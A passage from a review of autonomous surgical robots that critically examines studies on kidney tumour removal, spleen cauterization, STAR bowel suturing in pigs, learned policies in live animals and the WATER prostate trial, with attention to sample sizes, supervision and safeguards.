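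Counting tasks instead of operations would not raise the lower limit on the success rate for a whole operation, even if the tasks were independent. With 136 successes, the lower limit for a single task is about 97.8%. An operation succeeds only if all 17 tasks do, so its lower limit is 0.978 to the power of 17, or about 69%, the same as the limit calculated from the eight operations.

A thousand operations may be more than necessary, because the supervising surgeon can catch some errors before they injure the patient. If surgeons caught nine out of ten dangerous errors in time, the robot could make such an error in 3% of operations and still injure only 0.3% of patients. Ruling out a dangerous-error rate of 3% or more takes about 100 operations without such an error. However, the developer would then have to show that surgeons catch nine in ten, which requires a separate experiment with its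 own sample size. The trials would also have to include the abnormal organs that Hansen and colleagues excluded. Otherwise, even 1,000 successes would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform in the patients with whom surgeons themselves have difficulty.

### How a robot finds where to cut

A robot placing clips works on a tube that the camera can see, but in dissection and tumour removal it has to follow a surface inside the tissue. That surface may be a natural plane between two organs or an invisible boundary a few millimetres outside a tumour. Cutting changes the tissue's shape, so the robot has to keep locating the surface.

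The simplest solution is to have a person draw the cutting line. In *ProCut* (2026), an operator marks the path on the endoscope image, then grasps and stretches a piece of chicken skin by teleoperation. The robot cuts along the path in short steps with an electrosurgical tool. After each step, the software estimates where the cut went, compares that with the plan and adjusts the rest of the path. It can also detect when the tool has not cut all the way through. A version that followed the original path without feedback drifted off the line and did not finish. The operator still does much of the skilled work, because choosing the plane and putting the right tension on it are a large part of what makes dissection difficult.

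A policy can also learn to recognise the plane from demonstrations. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) describes a policy trained on 200 demonstrations of cutting between the gallbladder and the liver, a step that SRT-H does not attempt. The robot has to grasp the gallbladder, pull it to the left, move its other arm to the boundary between the organs and make a cutting motion there. This tests whether the policy can find the plane, but freeing a whole gallbladder would take many such cuts, and the boundary would move after each one.

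When removing a tumour, a surgeon also tries to take a rim of healthy tissue, called the margin. If the cut passes through the tumour, cancer cells may stay behind, and this may not be known until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* lists only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a whole tumour-like mass by itself, and none involved cutting a margin underneath a solid tumour. In one, the robot peeled a rubber tumour out of a soft pad with no margin. In another, it cut a block of tissue from a pig's tongue around a mock tumour that had no thickness. The third concerned reopening a blocked airway, where surgeons can accept leaving some tumour behind.

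### Removing kidney tumours

The robot in the partial nephrectomy study cuts out a kidney tumour with a 6 mm margin. The team, which includes Krieger and others who built STAR, tested it on hydrogel kidneys instead of animal tissue, casting them in moulds based on four patients' scans. A real kidney collapses once it leaves the body and loses its blood pressure, and the artificial tumours that can be inserted into one are unrealistically small. Hydrogel conducts electricity, so an electrosurgical tool can cut it, unlike silicone.

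Before each operation, software takes the patient's scan and simulates the kidney in about 10,000 partly cut and stretched states. A neural network trains on these until it can infer the position of the hidden tumour from the shape of the visible surface. The operation then goes as follows:

1. A depth camera captures the kidney's surface, and the network estimates where the tumour, the margin and the rest of the kidney lie.
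2. The software plans a circular cut around the tumour. A supervisor looks at the plan on a screen and approves it or asks for a new one.
3. The robot makes the cut, and its other arm attaches a suction cup to the tumour and lifts it.
4. The camera captures the surface again, the network updates its estimate, and the software plans a cut about 3 mm further under the tumour. The supervisor has to approve this plan too.
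5. The robot cuts, the suction arm pulls the tumour a little further away, and the sequence repeats until the tumour is free.

To test whether repeated scanning mattered, the team also ran a version that scanned once and then assumed the tumour and its margin moved rigidly with the suction cup. An experienced kidney surgeon removed tumours from the same four models by hand.

| | Robot, scanning before every cut | Robot, scanning once | Surgeon |
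|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours attempted | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Removed with a clean margin | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average margin | 6.4 mm | 3.8 mm (three tumours) | 4.3 mm |
| Thinnest point of the margin, on average | 2.2 mm | None (tumour punctured) | 0.6 mm |
| Kidney material removed | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Average time | 12 min | 6.5 min | 3 min 46 s |

The version that took only one scan punctured three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth attempt because the cutting tool had come too close to the suction cup. The cup had pulled on the margin and stretched it, so tissue that the software treated as 6 mm thick was thinner. This is the study's most useful result because it directly shows that a plan for soft tissue goes out of date within a single operation, and that enough new measurements can keep it usable.

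The comparison with the surgeon is harder to interpret. The robot's margin was more even than the surgeon's and never came as close to the tumour, but the robot removed more than twice as much of the kidney and took three times as long. Nobody had asked the surgeon to aim for a 6 mm margin, and the surgeon did the deep cutting with scissors. The team does not claim that the robot was equivalent or superior to the surgeon.

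All 77 cuts left a clean margin, with a mean error of 1.6 mm from the target. As with SRT-H's tasks, the cuts are not independent trials, because each one reshapes the tissue for the next. Counting the eight tumours instead gives the same lower limit of 69% on the success rate, and even eight overstates the number of independent trials, because the robot operated on each of the four kidney models twice. Surgeons leave tumour at the edge of the specimen in about 5.5% of real partial nephrectomies. To rule out a higher rate, the robot would have to remove 53 tumours in a row without leaving any at the edge, which is far more feasible than 1,000.

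The robot achieved its perfect score with human help. The supervisor approved 77 plans and asked for a new one 20 times, eight of them in one operation. The usual cause was an error in separating the kidney from its background in the camera data, which could shift the network's estimate of the tumour's position a long way. When the team left out a step that trims unreliable points from the edge of the image, the average error in locating the tumour's centre rose from 2.1 mm to 13.2 mm. On one small tumour, the suction cup lost its grip three times and a person reattached it. An assistant also switched the electrosurgical current on by hand. The clean margins were therefore the joint result of the robot's work and close supervision, and the tests don't show how many tumours the robot would have punctured if it had carried out the 20 rejected plans.

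Kim and colleagues accept that SRT-H will make small mistakes and train it to recover. The kidney team instead argues that a person should check each plan before the robot acts, because recovery is no use when nobody can see the mistake, and a cut into a tumour may spread cancer cells before anyone knows about it. Both approaches are sensible for their own tasks. A misplaced clip applier is visible and can be moved back, but a cut 6 mm too deep can be neither seen nor reversed, which is a good reason not to use SRT-H's method on tumours without changing it.

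The supervisor's other safeguard is the robot's low speed. The tool moves through tissue at no more than 2 mm per second, which the team says gives the supervisor about three seconds to react across a 6 mm margin. At the thinnest point of the average specimen, the margin was 2.2 mm, which leaves about one second. The team acknowledges that approving the plan is the stronger protection.

### Sealing a bleeding spleen

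Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, reproduced bleeding in dead pig spleens. They tied tubes into the artery and vein of each spleen and pumped warm artificial blood through them at a realistic pressure, so that the spleen bled when cut with a scalpel. The artificial blood contained egg white, because its protein coagulates under heat, and salt to carry the cauterizing current.

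The robot has one arm for suction and another with an electrosurgical hook. A neural network outlines the pooled blood in the endoscope image, and the software uses that outline to estimate the position of the wound. After a supervisor confirms the estimate, the suction arm sweeps along the wound to clear it. The hook then moves over the surface in parallel strokes at 1 mm per second to coagulate the tissue, while a person presses the pedal that turns on the current. Smoke may hide the instruments by this stage, so the robot stops steering by the camera and follows strokes the software has calculated in advance.

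Across seven wounds, the hook treated an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface. Coverage was about 98% or higher in four wounds, and 68%, 68% and 49% in the other three. In the worst case, a cut 2 cm deep, the hook got stuck in the wound. In another, it scarred tissue on its way out, partly because of how the person timed the pedal. Coverage was low in all three because the software had no three-dimensional model of the surface and treated the spleen as flat. The hook has to stay just above the tissue to coagulate it properly.

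The robot also did not reliably detect when a tool had touched the spleen. A neural network detected contact from the image, and over a smooth pool of blood it sometimes registered contact while the tool was still in the air. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training videos, in which a surgeon usually approached from the side, whereas the robot came down from above. A learned component can fail in this way even on familiar tissue, because the robot moves differently from the surgeon in its training videos.

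Fan and colleagues reported coverage but did not measure blood loss before and after, so their results do not show whether the bleeding stopped. Their software was also too slow for a full test under continuous flow. All seven wounds were on one spleen, which counts as a single specimen by the standard used for the windpipes. The study is best read as a useful list of engineering problems.

In both the kidney and the spleen study, the robot controlled the path and speed of the electrosurgical tool, while a person controlled the current with a pedal. Motion and current are hard to separate in practice because a hook that lingers burns deeper, and one that is still live as it leaves the wound burns whatever it passes. Having a person work the pedal makes it easy to stop but introduces timing errors. The learned policy in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) has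 since activated the current itself in live rabbits, completing three of four operations.

### What tissue outside the body lacks

Many errors produce no visible sign in tissue without blood flow. A partly closed clip on an artery looks much like a fully closed one because no pressure pushes against it. In SRT-H's tests, a clamp also held back bile that might have leaked past a loose clip on the duct. In a patient, blood from a nicked artery would cover the view within seconds, whereas the red dye in SRT-H's tests changed the colour of the scene but did not keep flowing. Blood flow also carries heat away from tissue, so a power setting that seals a dead organ neatly may have a different effect on a living one.

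The organs also lie still. A patient who breathes 14 times a minute takes just over four seconds per breath, and SRT-H's upper policy issues an instruction every three seconds. The tissue could move through most of a breath between two instructions, and the lower policy would have to follow that motion using movements learned on motionless organs. The kidney robot measures the surface, moves its camera aside and then cuts, so it works only if the kidney doesn't move after the measurement.

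An ex vivo test can only show what someone can see or scan on the day, because dead tissue cannot heal, scar or become infected. Some injuries take days to appear. A burn near the bile duct can look harmless during the operation and cause a leak a week later, and a kidney that has lost too much tissue may work poorly for years.

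## Operations on live animals

Few teams have tested automated surgical robots on live animals, and the main studies each used the automated system on one to four animals. STAR, the bowel-suturing robot, has the longest record, having operated on four pigs in a study published in 2016 and four more in one published in 2022. More recently, teams have used learned policies to clip a blood vessel in a pig and to cut off rabbits' appendixes with electric current.

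### STAR in open surgery, 2016

The first version of STAR sewed bowel that surgeons had brought out of the abdomen and held still. Two cameras tracked fluorescent markers that people had placed in the tissue. A near-infrared camera found each marker's position in the image, and a plenoptic camera, which can measure depth from a single shot, measured its distance. Vision Systems Design's *Smart robot performs vision-assisted surgery* explains that the plenoptic camera was slower, so the software updated depth less often than image position and combined the results. The software then fitted a line between the markers and calculated the number, spacing and alignment of the stitches along it. A person supervised each part of each stitch.

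The team began with dead pig tissue. STAR closed straight cuts and joined the ends of severed bowel, and surgeons did the same tasks by open hand sewing, with keyhole instruments and with da Vinci. Five surgeons took part, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016). STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did, and the bowel it sewed withstood nearly twice as much pressure before leaking as hand-sewn bowel, according to Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*. The number of misplaced needles did not differ significantly between the methods. STAR was slower than surgeons using open hand sewing or da Vinci.

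All four live pigs survived without complications, but STAR's fastest operation on exposed bowel took 35 minutes, while an experienced surgeon took eight. *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, a press release from Children's National, the hospital where the team worked, compares STAR's time with the 30 to 90 minutes that joining bowel by keyhole surgery usually takes in patients. That comparison is generous to STAR, which was not operating through keyhole incisions.

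News reports differed on how much help the robot had. Strickland wrote in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that researchers intervened in about 40% of trials and that STAR did the rest on its own, while Scientific American wrote that it was autonomous for 60% of the experiment. Saeidi and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2016 study, later reported that STAR had placed 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment. This is a much weaker result than finishing 60% of operations alone. If each stitch had an independent 57.8% chance of needing no help, STAR would place ten in a row without help less than 1% of the time.

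Blake Hannaford, a roboticist at the University of Washington who was not involved, called the work a breakthrough but doubted its clinical value. Surgeons often join bowel with a stapler, which takes seconds. Neither the 2016 study nor its successor included a stapled group, so even clearly better results than hand sewing would not show whether a hospital should want the robot. Peter Kim, the surgeon who led the project, said in 2016 that some or all of the technology could reach the bedside within two years, but the team was still operating on pigs in 2022.

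### The keyhole version on artificial bowel

In the 2022 study, the team moved the operation inside the abdomen. The neural network recognised pauses in breathing from the markers' positions over the previous two seconds. It was correct in 91.5% of tests on artificial bowel and 90% of samples from live pigs. The better of two conventional methods was correct 76% of the time on artificial bowel and 58% in pigs, where conditions varied more.

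Some of the markers stayed behind in the pigs' scar tissue, and regulators may not readily approve leaving them in patients. Saeidi and colleagues trained another network to find the corners of the bowel without markers. It was accurate, but they trained and tested it on alternate frames from one 45-second video of artificial bowel, so the test images closely resembled the training images.

Four surgeons from two Washington hospitals each joined artificial bowel with hand-held keyhole instruments and again with the da Vinci robot. STAR completed five joins while an operator chose between its plans.

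| | STAR | Surgeons, hand-held instruments | Surgeons, da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches in total | 118 | 111 | 139 |
| Corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Spacing, mean ± standard deviation | 3.05 ± 0.80 mm | 2.28 ± 1.04 mm | 1.58 ± 0.65 mm |
| Spacing, variation relative to the mean | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Bite depth, mean ± standard deviation | 3.05 ± 0.91 mm | 2.02 ± 1.10 mm | 1.69 ± 0.55 mm |
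| Bite depth, variation relative to the mean | 30% | 54% | 33% |
| Time | 55 ± 3 min | 51 ± 33 min | 32 ± 9 min |

STAR needed significantly fewer corrections than the surgeons did with either method, but the team counted corrections differently for the surgeons and the robot. It counted a correction for a surgeon who pushed a needle in and immediately pulled it out, and for STAR when the operator intervened to move the tool and repeat the stitch. STAR needed 20 corrections, 12 of them at the corners of the bowel.

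The claim that STAR sews more evenly than surgeons using da Vinci depends on the choice of statistic. The team divided the standard deviation by the mean, reasoning that closely spaced stitches vary less in millimetres. By that measure, STAR's spacing was more even and its bite depth about as even as the surgeons'. Measured by standard deviation alone, in millimetres, the surgeons varied less on both. They also placed about 35 stitches per join, compared with STAR's 24. A gap two standard deviations above the mean is about 4.7 mm for STAR and 2.9 mm for da Vinci, and a leak is more likely to start at a wide gap than at an average one.

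Each stitch can restrict the blood supply to the tissue it holds, so closer stitches are not necessarily better. The surgeons were told to sew as they would in a patient, while STAR aimed for a spacing of 3 mm. The comparison therefore shows that STAR can keep to a chosen spacing, but not that 3 mm was a better choice than the surgeons' own. The team also pumped fluid through the joins in an MRI scanner. The flow was smoothest through STAR's joins and most turbulent through those sewn with hand-held instruments, which is some evidence that STAR lined up the edges well.

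STAR was clearly slower than da Vinci. Planning and supervision took almost 20 of its 55 minutes, so faster cameras and fewer approvals could remove most of the difference. But its times varied little from one join to the next, which would help a hospital schedule operations.

### The keyhole version in four pigs

STAR was less autonomous in live pigs than on artificial bowel because the operator had to approve each firing of the needle. The preprint, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (2021), claimed level 3, "conditional autonomy", for the system, while the published version uses the vaguer term "enhanced autonomy". Level 2 seems fairer for the pig operations. Labels also differed for STAR's closure of hernias in live pigs, which another group presented as "fully autonomous" in 2020 but Saeidi and colleagues put at level 2.

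A surgeon joined the bowel of a fifth pig with hand-held keyhole instruments. After a week, the team removed the joined section from each animal and measured the widest pin that would pass through it. They then raised the pressure inside until the section leaked or the pressure reached 62 mmHg, a limit chosen to preserve the tissue for examination under a microscope.

| | Pressure reached | Width of opening | Stitches | Corrections | Time | Weight change in a week |
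|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 12 mmHg | 85% | 24 | 4 | 60 min | +3.7 kg |
| STAR, pig 2 | 6 mmHg | 85% | 17 | 7 | 56 min | +1.9 kg |
| STAR, pig 3 | 62 mmHg (limit) | 90% | 24 | 11 | 66 min | −1.8 kg |
| STAR, pig 4 | 62 mmHg (limit) | 95% | 21 | 7 | 67 min | −1.7 kg |
| Surgeon, pig 5 | 62 mmHg (limit) | 90% | 21 | 9 | 26 min | +2.0 kg |

Two of STAR's four joins leaked at a fifth of the test limit or less, but the surgeon's held. One control animal is too few to show whether the surgeon or the robot was better, since another pig sewn by the same surgeon might have leaked at 6 mmHg too. Axel Krieger, the senior author, said of the four animals that STAR "produced significantly better results than humans performing the same procedure", according to IET's *Robot successfully performs surgery on a pig without human assistance*. The significant differences came from artificial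 bowel. In the pigs, STAR took more than twice as long as the surgeon and did no better on leak pressure. It placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, against the surgeon's 57%, but the control had only 21 stitches, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

STAR's first-attempt rate had been 83% on artificial bowel, 17 points higher than in the pigs. This suggests that tests on phantoms can overstate performance in live animals, even when the phantoms move and deform. The operator also had to shift the tool further in the pigs, by up to 8 mm.

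Unexpectedly, the two pigs with weak joins gained weight, and the two with strong joins lost it. With only four animals this may be chance, but it suggests that neither weight nor join strength alone is a good measure of how well the robot operated. The team saw no difference under the microscope between the healing of STAR's joins and the surgeon's.

Kim argued for the robot in 2016 on the grounds that a significant leak multiplies a patient's risk of dying by three to ten, so a technology that prevents leaks would save lives. For STAR to do this, its evenly placed stitches must produce a stronger seal, and the seal must stay stronger as the tissue heals. The 2016 tests on dead tissue support the claim that the seal is stronger at first, but the 2022 operations on pigs don't support the claim that this advantage lasts through healing.

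### Learned policies in live pigs

STAR follows programmed rules, but in 2025 Long and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported that policies learned by trial and error in a simulator could work in a live pig. The university had developed the simulator, SurRoL, with Johns Hopkins. The policies ran on a physical robot with no further training.

The team split the job into parts to make this work. Vision models trained on large collections of images identify what the endoscope shows and estimate depth. The policy chooses movements, and a conventional controller uses the live image to steer the instrument precisely. Because the vision models handle much of the difference between simulated and real scenes, the simulator doesn't have to reproduce every reflection on wet tissue. Unlike STAR, the system needed no markers or extra sensors.

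After tests on pig stomachs with their arteries still attached, a robot made by Cornerstone Robotics pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in one live pig of about 30 kg. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery* describes the robot as working in a "supervised autonomy safety mode". The headline is misleading, since a clinical validation would involve patients. CUHK claims more narrowly that these were the first tests on a live animal in which a robot automated several surgical tasks. One of the company's founders was a corresponding author of the study.

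Tissue retraction and gauze handling suit early automation well because a surgeon can undo the robot's mistakes, by releasing tissue it has pulled too far or putting dropped gauze back. Clipping is less suitable because a clip on the wrong vessel blocks blood flow through it until someone notices. Neither announcement includes success rates or the animal's condition afterwards, so they show that the transfer from simulator to pig can work, but not how often it does.

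In December 2025, MicroPort MedBot, a Chinese maker of surgical robots, reported a more ambitious test: a gallbladder operation on a pig in which 88% of steps succeeded at the first attempt. The company is the source for that figure. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the company counted, or whether the robot or a person dealt with the failures. If the operation had 17 independent steps, as many as SRT-H's tasks on dead tissue, a robot with an 88% success rate would get through all of them at the first attempt only about 11% of the time. A robot that reliably notices a failure and tries again could still be useful, provided that the failed attempt did no damage. (Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, removed two pigs' gallbladders with a humanoid robot, but a person teleoperated it.)

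### Removing rabbits' appendixes

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, from Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota, describes a learned policy that controlled electrosurgery in live rabbits. Unusually, surgeons produced the training data with ordinary hand-held instruments rather than by teleoperating a robot. A small sensor unit clipped to each instrument's shaft measured its tilt, rotation and depth and how far its jaws were open. Another channel recorded the electrosurgery pedal.

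In one session, the team recorded 1,003 attempts in four live rabbits and kept 849, which lasted 135 minutes in total. An appendix can be cut off only once, so in each rabbit the surgeon rehearsed the cut several times, using the pedal but no current, before making one real cut. The policy therefore learned its one irreversible action almost entirely from rehearsals, much as SRT-H did.

Before using live animals, the team compared 31 designs in a simulator built from scans of a dead rabbit's organs, with 16 runs each. The designs that copied the surgeon's recordings most closely were often the least safe. As the team retrained more of the network that interprets images, the copying error fell slightly, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. The first sensor units also reported depth about a third of a second later than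 tilt. When the team left that delay uncorrected, successful lifts of the appendix fell from 81% of runs to 19%, even though the copying error improved. GR00T-H, the large model that did best on the suturing pads, never closed the instrument's jaws on tissue in this simulator.

The policy divides the operation into four phases: approaching the appendix with the grasper, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. Its input covers only the last fifth of a second, which isn't enough to identify the current phase. A second network was meant to do this from the video. On a dead rabbit, that network typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds. With the endoscope used in the live animals, its output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time, about the same as guessing at random among the four phases. The surgeon therefore chose each phase by pressing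 a key.

This is a major limitation of the result, because a person made the surgical judgement that the appendix was properly lifted and it was time to cut. The failed network was still used to estimate how far each phase had progressed, and the policy worked despite any errors in those estimates.

The current could flow only if five conditions held at once:

1. The policy's signal to fire exceeded a set threshold.
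2. The policy had asked to fire twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
4. The electrosurgery function was armed.
5. An operator interlock allowed it.

The first two checks filter out a momentary error in the policy's output, and the third prevents an open instrument from burning anything it touches. None of the automatic checks detects what is between the jaws. If the policy had closed them on a loop of bowel and sent the command for current twice, only a person could have stopped it. In recordings held back from training, the policy fired wrongly 1.9% of the time and failed to fire 3.2% of the time, within the limits of 5% and 30% the team had set beforehand. The stricter limit on false firing makes sense because a missed firing usually causes only a delay.

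In each of four new rabbits, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their starting position against the demonstrations and handed over control. The policy completed three operations, in 34, 17 and 15 seconds, and applied the current for between 3 and 4.6 seconds in each. The jaws were closed whenever the current was on. The instruments stayed within 0.84 mm of the pivot point at the abdominal wall, against a limit of 5 mm. The only breaches of that limit that day happened while a person was teleoperating the arms.

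In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the left arm with its joints poorly placed to produce the movements the tool needed. A safeguard that monitors the joints' limits stopped the arm before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. The policy didn't cause that failure, but a hospital would still count it, since the patient needs the whole system to work. This was also about the easiest takeover possible, because no instrument was holding or burning tissue when the robot stopped. It is not yet known what would happen if the safeguard stopped the arm halfway through a cut.

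Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 25%, at 95% confidence. Counting only the three operations in which the policy acted raises the lower limit to 37%. There was no comparison group. All four rabbits survived for a week with no visible abnormality, including the one whose operation the surgeon finished, so survival is weak evidence about the policy. The policy's part in the operations was also short. Surgeons usually remove an appendix because it is inflamed, and an inflamed appendix may be swollen, fragile and stuck to its surroundings. The tests don't seem to have included any of these conditions.

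The team concludes that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue, because training first on dead rabbits reduced the copying error when they used only a quarter of the live recordings, but made little difference once they used half or more. This shows that the live recordings were sufficient, but to show that they were necessary, the team would have had to test a policy trained only on dead rabbits in a live rabbit.

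### A robot that moves the camera

Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, automated the work of the assistant who holds the camera. A surgeon removed a pig's kidney with hand-held keyhole instruments while a robot arm pointed the endoscope. Removing a kidney takes far longer than making a cut or placing a clip, so the software had to handle everything that happened during the operation.

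The camera-control system works in three stages. A neural network identifies the phase of the operation and what each instrument is doing to which tissue, such as an ultrasonic scalpel dissecting fat. A model based on recordings of surgeons' eye movements then estimates where the surgeon is looking. Finally, the system applies explicit rules to determine whether to move the camera. It keeps the scalpel near the centre of the view during delicate dissection, but holds a steady wide view when the surgeon is pushing bowel out of the way. A surgeon can trace each camera movement back to a rule.

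A surgeon with 27 years' experience removed the first pig's kidney in 16.2 minutes. The robot controlled the camera for 90.8% of that time, and people intervened only to wipe the lens. A surgeon with five years' experience took 35.4 minutes to remove the second pig's kidney, with 76.6% of the time automated and four interventions. The second pig's bowel swelled, and the network misclassified it as the fatty tissue that surgeons cut through around a kidney. When the surgeon used the scalpel to hold the bowel aside, the software classified the action as dissection and moved the endoscope closer. The endoscope touched the bowel several times, which smeared the lens but caused no injury that the team could see.

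For comparison, a human assistant held the camera while the team removed the second pig's other kidney. Gao and colleagues report a "modest increase" in time with the robot, from 21.0 to 25.8 minutes. But 25.8 is the average of 16.2 and 35.4, so it includes the expert's fast operation on a different animal. In the pig that had both kinds of assistance, the operation took 14.4 minutes longer with the robot (35.4 minutes) than with the human (21.0). The swollen bowel and the order of the operations may explain some of that difference, but comparing operations on the same pig is still fairer, and it shows a much larger increase with the robot.

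The robot gave a steadier picture than the human assistant. In matched clips of 80 frames, the image moved an average of 1.7 pixels per frame with the robot and 3.9 with the human. Over the whole dissection around the kidney, the scalpel was in the central part of the view 78% of the time with the robot and 46% with the human. This measure favours the robot, whose rules were written to centre the scalpel. The surgeon's ratings of mental and physical effort also improved, but the surgeon knew which assistant was at work. In a separate test on a phantom, the robot did better than an average human assistant but worse than an expert, who could anticipate where the surgeon would go next.

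### What so few animals leave unknown

| Study | Task | Animals | What people did | Comparison | Outcome | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2016 | Joining bowel in open surgery | 4 pigs | Placed markers, supervised each step, adjusted about 4 in 10 stitches | Surgeon sewing by hand | All joins completed, 35 min at best against 8 | Survived without complications |
| STAR, 2022 | Joining bowel by keyhole surgery | 4 pigs | Prepared the bowel, approved every stitch, corrected misses | 1 pig, surgeon with hand-held instruments | All joins completed, 2 weak when tested | 1 week, then pressure tests and microscopy |
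| Long and colleagues, 2025 | Retraction, gauze picking, vessel clipping | 1 pig | Supervised | None reported | All three tasks performed | None reported |
| MedBot, 2025 | Gallbladder operation | 1 pig | Unclear | None reported | 88% of steps succeeded first time, according to the company | None reported |
| Rabbit appendectomy, 2026 | Grasping, lifting and cutting off the appendix | 4 rabbits | Placed instruments, chose each phase | None | 3 of 4 completed | 1 week |
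| Gao and colleagues, 2026 | Moving the camera during kidney removal | 2 pigs | Performed the surgery, wiped the lens, intervened 4 times | Human assistant, second pig's other kidney | Both completed, steadier view | None after the operation |

If none of four animals has a serious complication after an operation, the true complication rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Useful comparisons need far more operations. If 5% of hand-sewn joins leaked and a robot halved that rate, a trial would need about 900 animals or patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No one is going to run a trial that large in pigs. Saeidi and colleagues used only one control, partly for ethical reasons.

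Gao and colleagues' idea of comparing two kidneys in one pig would also suit bowel surgery, and would let researchers learn more from each animal. A robot and a surgeon could each make one join in every pig, in random order. The same animal's blood supply and general health would then affect both joins, and eight pigs would give eight paired measurements of leak pressure. A severe leak at one join could inflame the other, so this design would work better for measuring the joins' strength than the animals' survival.

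A week of follow-up is long enough to reveal an early leak or an infection, but a join can narrow over weeks or months as the scar tightens. The 85% openings in two of STAR's pigs might have stayed the same or narrowed until they blocked the bowel. For vessel clipping, the most important delayed failure is a clip slipping off after the surgeon has closed the wound, which a test that ends with the operation can't detect. Camera control needs less follow-up, but a bruise on the bowel may not look serious until later.

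These animals differ from patients in ways that longer follow-up would not fix. Saeidi and colleagues list blood supply and contamination among the factors that determine whether a join heals, along with stitch size, spacing and tension. A healthy young pig has good blood flow to its bowel and no tumour. In a patient whose bowel has poor blood flow, a join with perfectly even stitches might still fail, or the evenness might matter more than it does in a healthy animal.

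Animal studies with few subjects are good at exposing faults that nobody anticipated. STAR's jaw could not fit around swollen bowel, which also misled the camera robot, a very different system. One animal was enough to reveal each problem. Developers should add swollen bowel to their bench tests before stating an operating domain for patients.

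## Trials in patients

Machines already carry out one step of some operations on patients while a surgeon supervises. They remove prostate tissue, mill bone, harvest hair follicles, reshape the cornea and drill the jaw for dental implants. None of them sews bowel or clips a bile duct. Randomised trials have compared AquaBeam, which cuts the prostate with a waterjet, and ROBODOC, which mills bone, with surgeons working by hand. These trials are the best evidence so far on how patients fare when a robot takes over a surgical step.

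### How surgeons and robots share the work

| Device | What the surgeon does beforehand | What the machine does | What the surgeon does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AquaBeam | Marks the contour of the cut on live ultrasound | Moves a waterjet through the marked volume | Watches the ultrasound and controls the pedal |
| ROBODOC and its successor, TSolution One | Plans the implant's position on a three-dimensional model of the bone | Mills the bone to fit the implant | Watches the cutter and can stop it |
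| ARTAS iX | Chooses the area and the settings | Tracks hair follicles, lines up a punch with each one and harvests it | Watches and adjusts |
| Lasers for correcting eyesight | Sets the correction and docks the eye | Cut a flap in the cornea and remove tissue beneath it | Watches and can stop them |
| Dental implant robots | Plans the implant on a scan and fixes a tracking marker to the teeth or jaw | Drill the hole for the implant | Watches and can stop them |

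In each case the surgeon finalizes the plan before the machine touches tissue, and the machine then carries it out. Gumbs and colleagues describe laser eye surgery as a programmed sequence that starts once the surgeon has set the parameters and attached the eye to the laser, a step called docking.

These machines avoid much of the difficulty that STAR had with moving bowel. Docking keeps the eye still, a rigid arm on the bed holds AquaBeam's probe inside the urethra, and trackers follow the bone and the jaw. Hair harvesting comes closest to working on a moving target, and the ARTAS software adjusts for the patient's movements, according to Lee and colleagues.

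In hair transplantation, a badly aimed punch ruins one follicle out of hundreds. An error can do more harm in the prostate, where the contour the surgeon plans must avoid the muscle that holds back urine, and in the cornea, which is only about half a millimetre thick.

### The WATER trial

An enlarged prostate squeezes the urethra and makes it hard to pass urine. In the standard operation, transurethral resection, the surgeon reaches the prostate through the urethra and shaves tissue away with an electrically heated wire loop. *WATER* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2018) compared that operation with AquaBeam at 17 sites in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

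A web-based system randomly assigned 184 men in a 2:1 ratio to waterjet treatment or standard resection, balancing the groups by site and symptom severity. Three men withdrew before treatment, leaving 116 in the waterjet group and 65 in the resection group. The men were 45 to 80 years old and had prostates of 30 to 80 mL. The trial excluded men taking anticoagulants, so its bleeding results may not apply to them.

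The surgeons knew which operation they were doing, but the patients and the separate team that carried out the follow-up visits did not. The main outcome was the International Prostate Symptom Score, a questionnaire on which patients rate their own symptoms from 0 to 35, so knowing that a robot had operated on them might have changed their answers. Questionnaires at each visit found no sign that the patients had worked out which operation they had had.

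| Outcome | Waterjet | Standard resection |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in symptom score at 6 months | 16.9 points | 15.1 points |
| Men with a safety event by 3 months | 26% | 42% |
| Lasting loss of function, such as ejaculation | 7% | 25% |
| Complications of grade 2 or above | 20% | 23% |
| Loss of ejaculation among sexually active men | 10% | 36% |
| Average fall in haemoglobin | 1.9 g/dL | 1.0 g/dL |
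| Men who needed a transfusion | 1 | 0 |
| Time spent cutting | 4 min | 27 min |
| Whole operation | 33 min | 36 min |
| Reduction in prostate volume | 31% | 44% |

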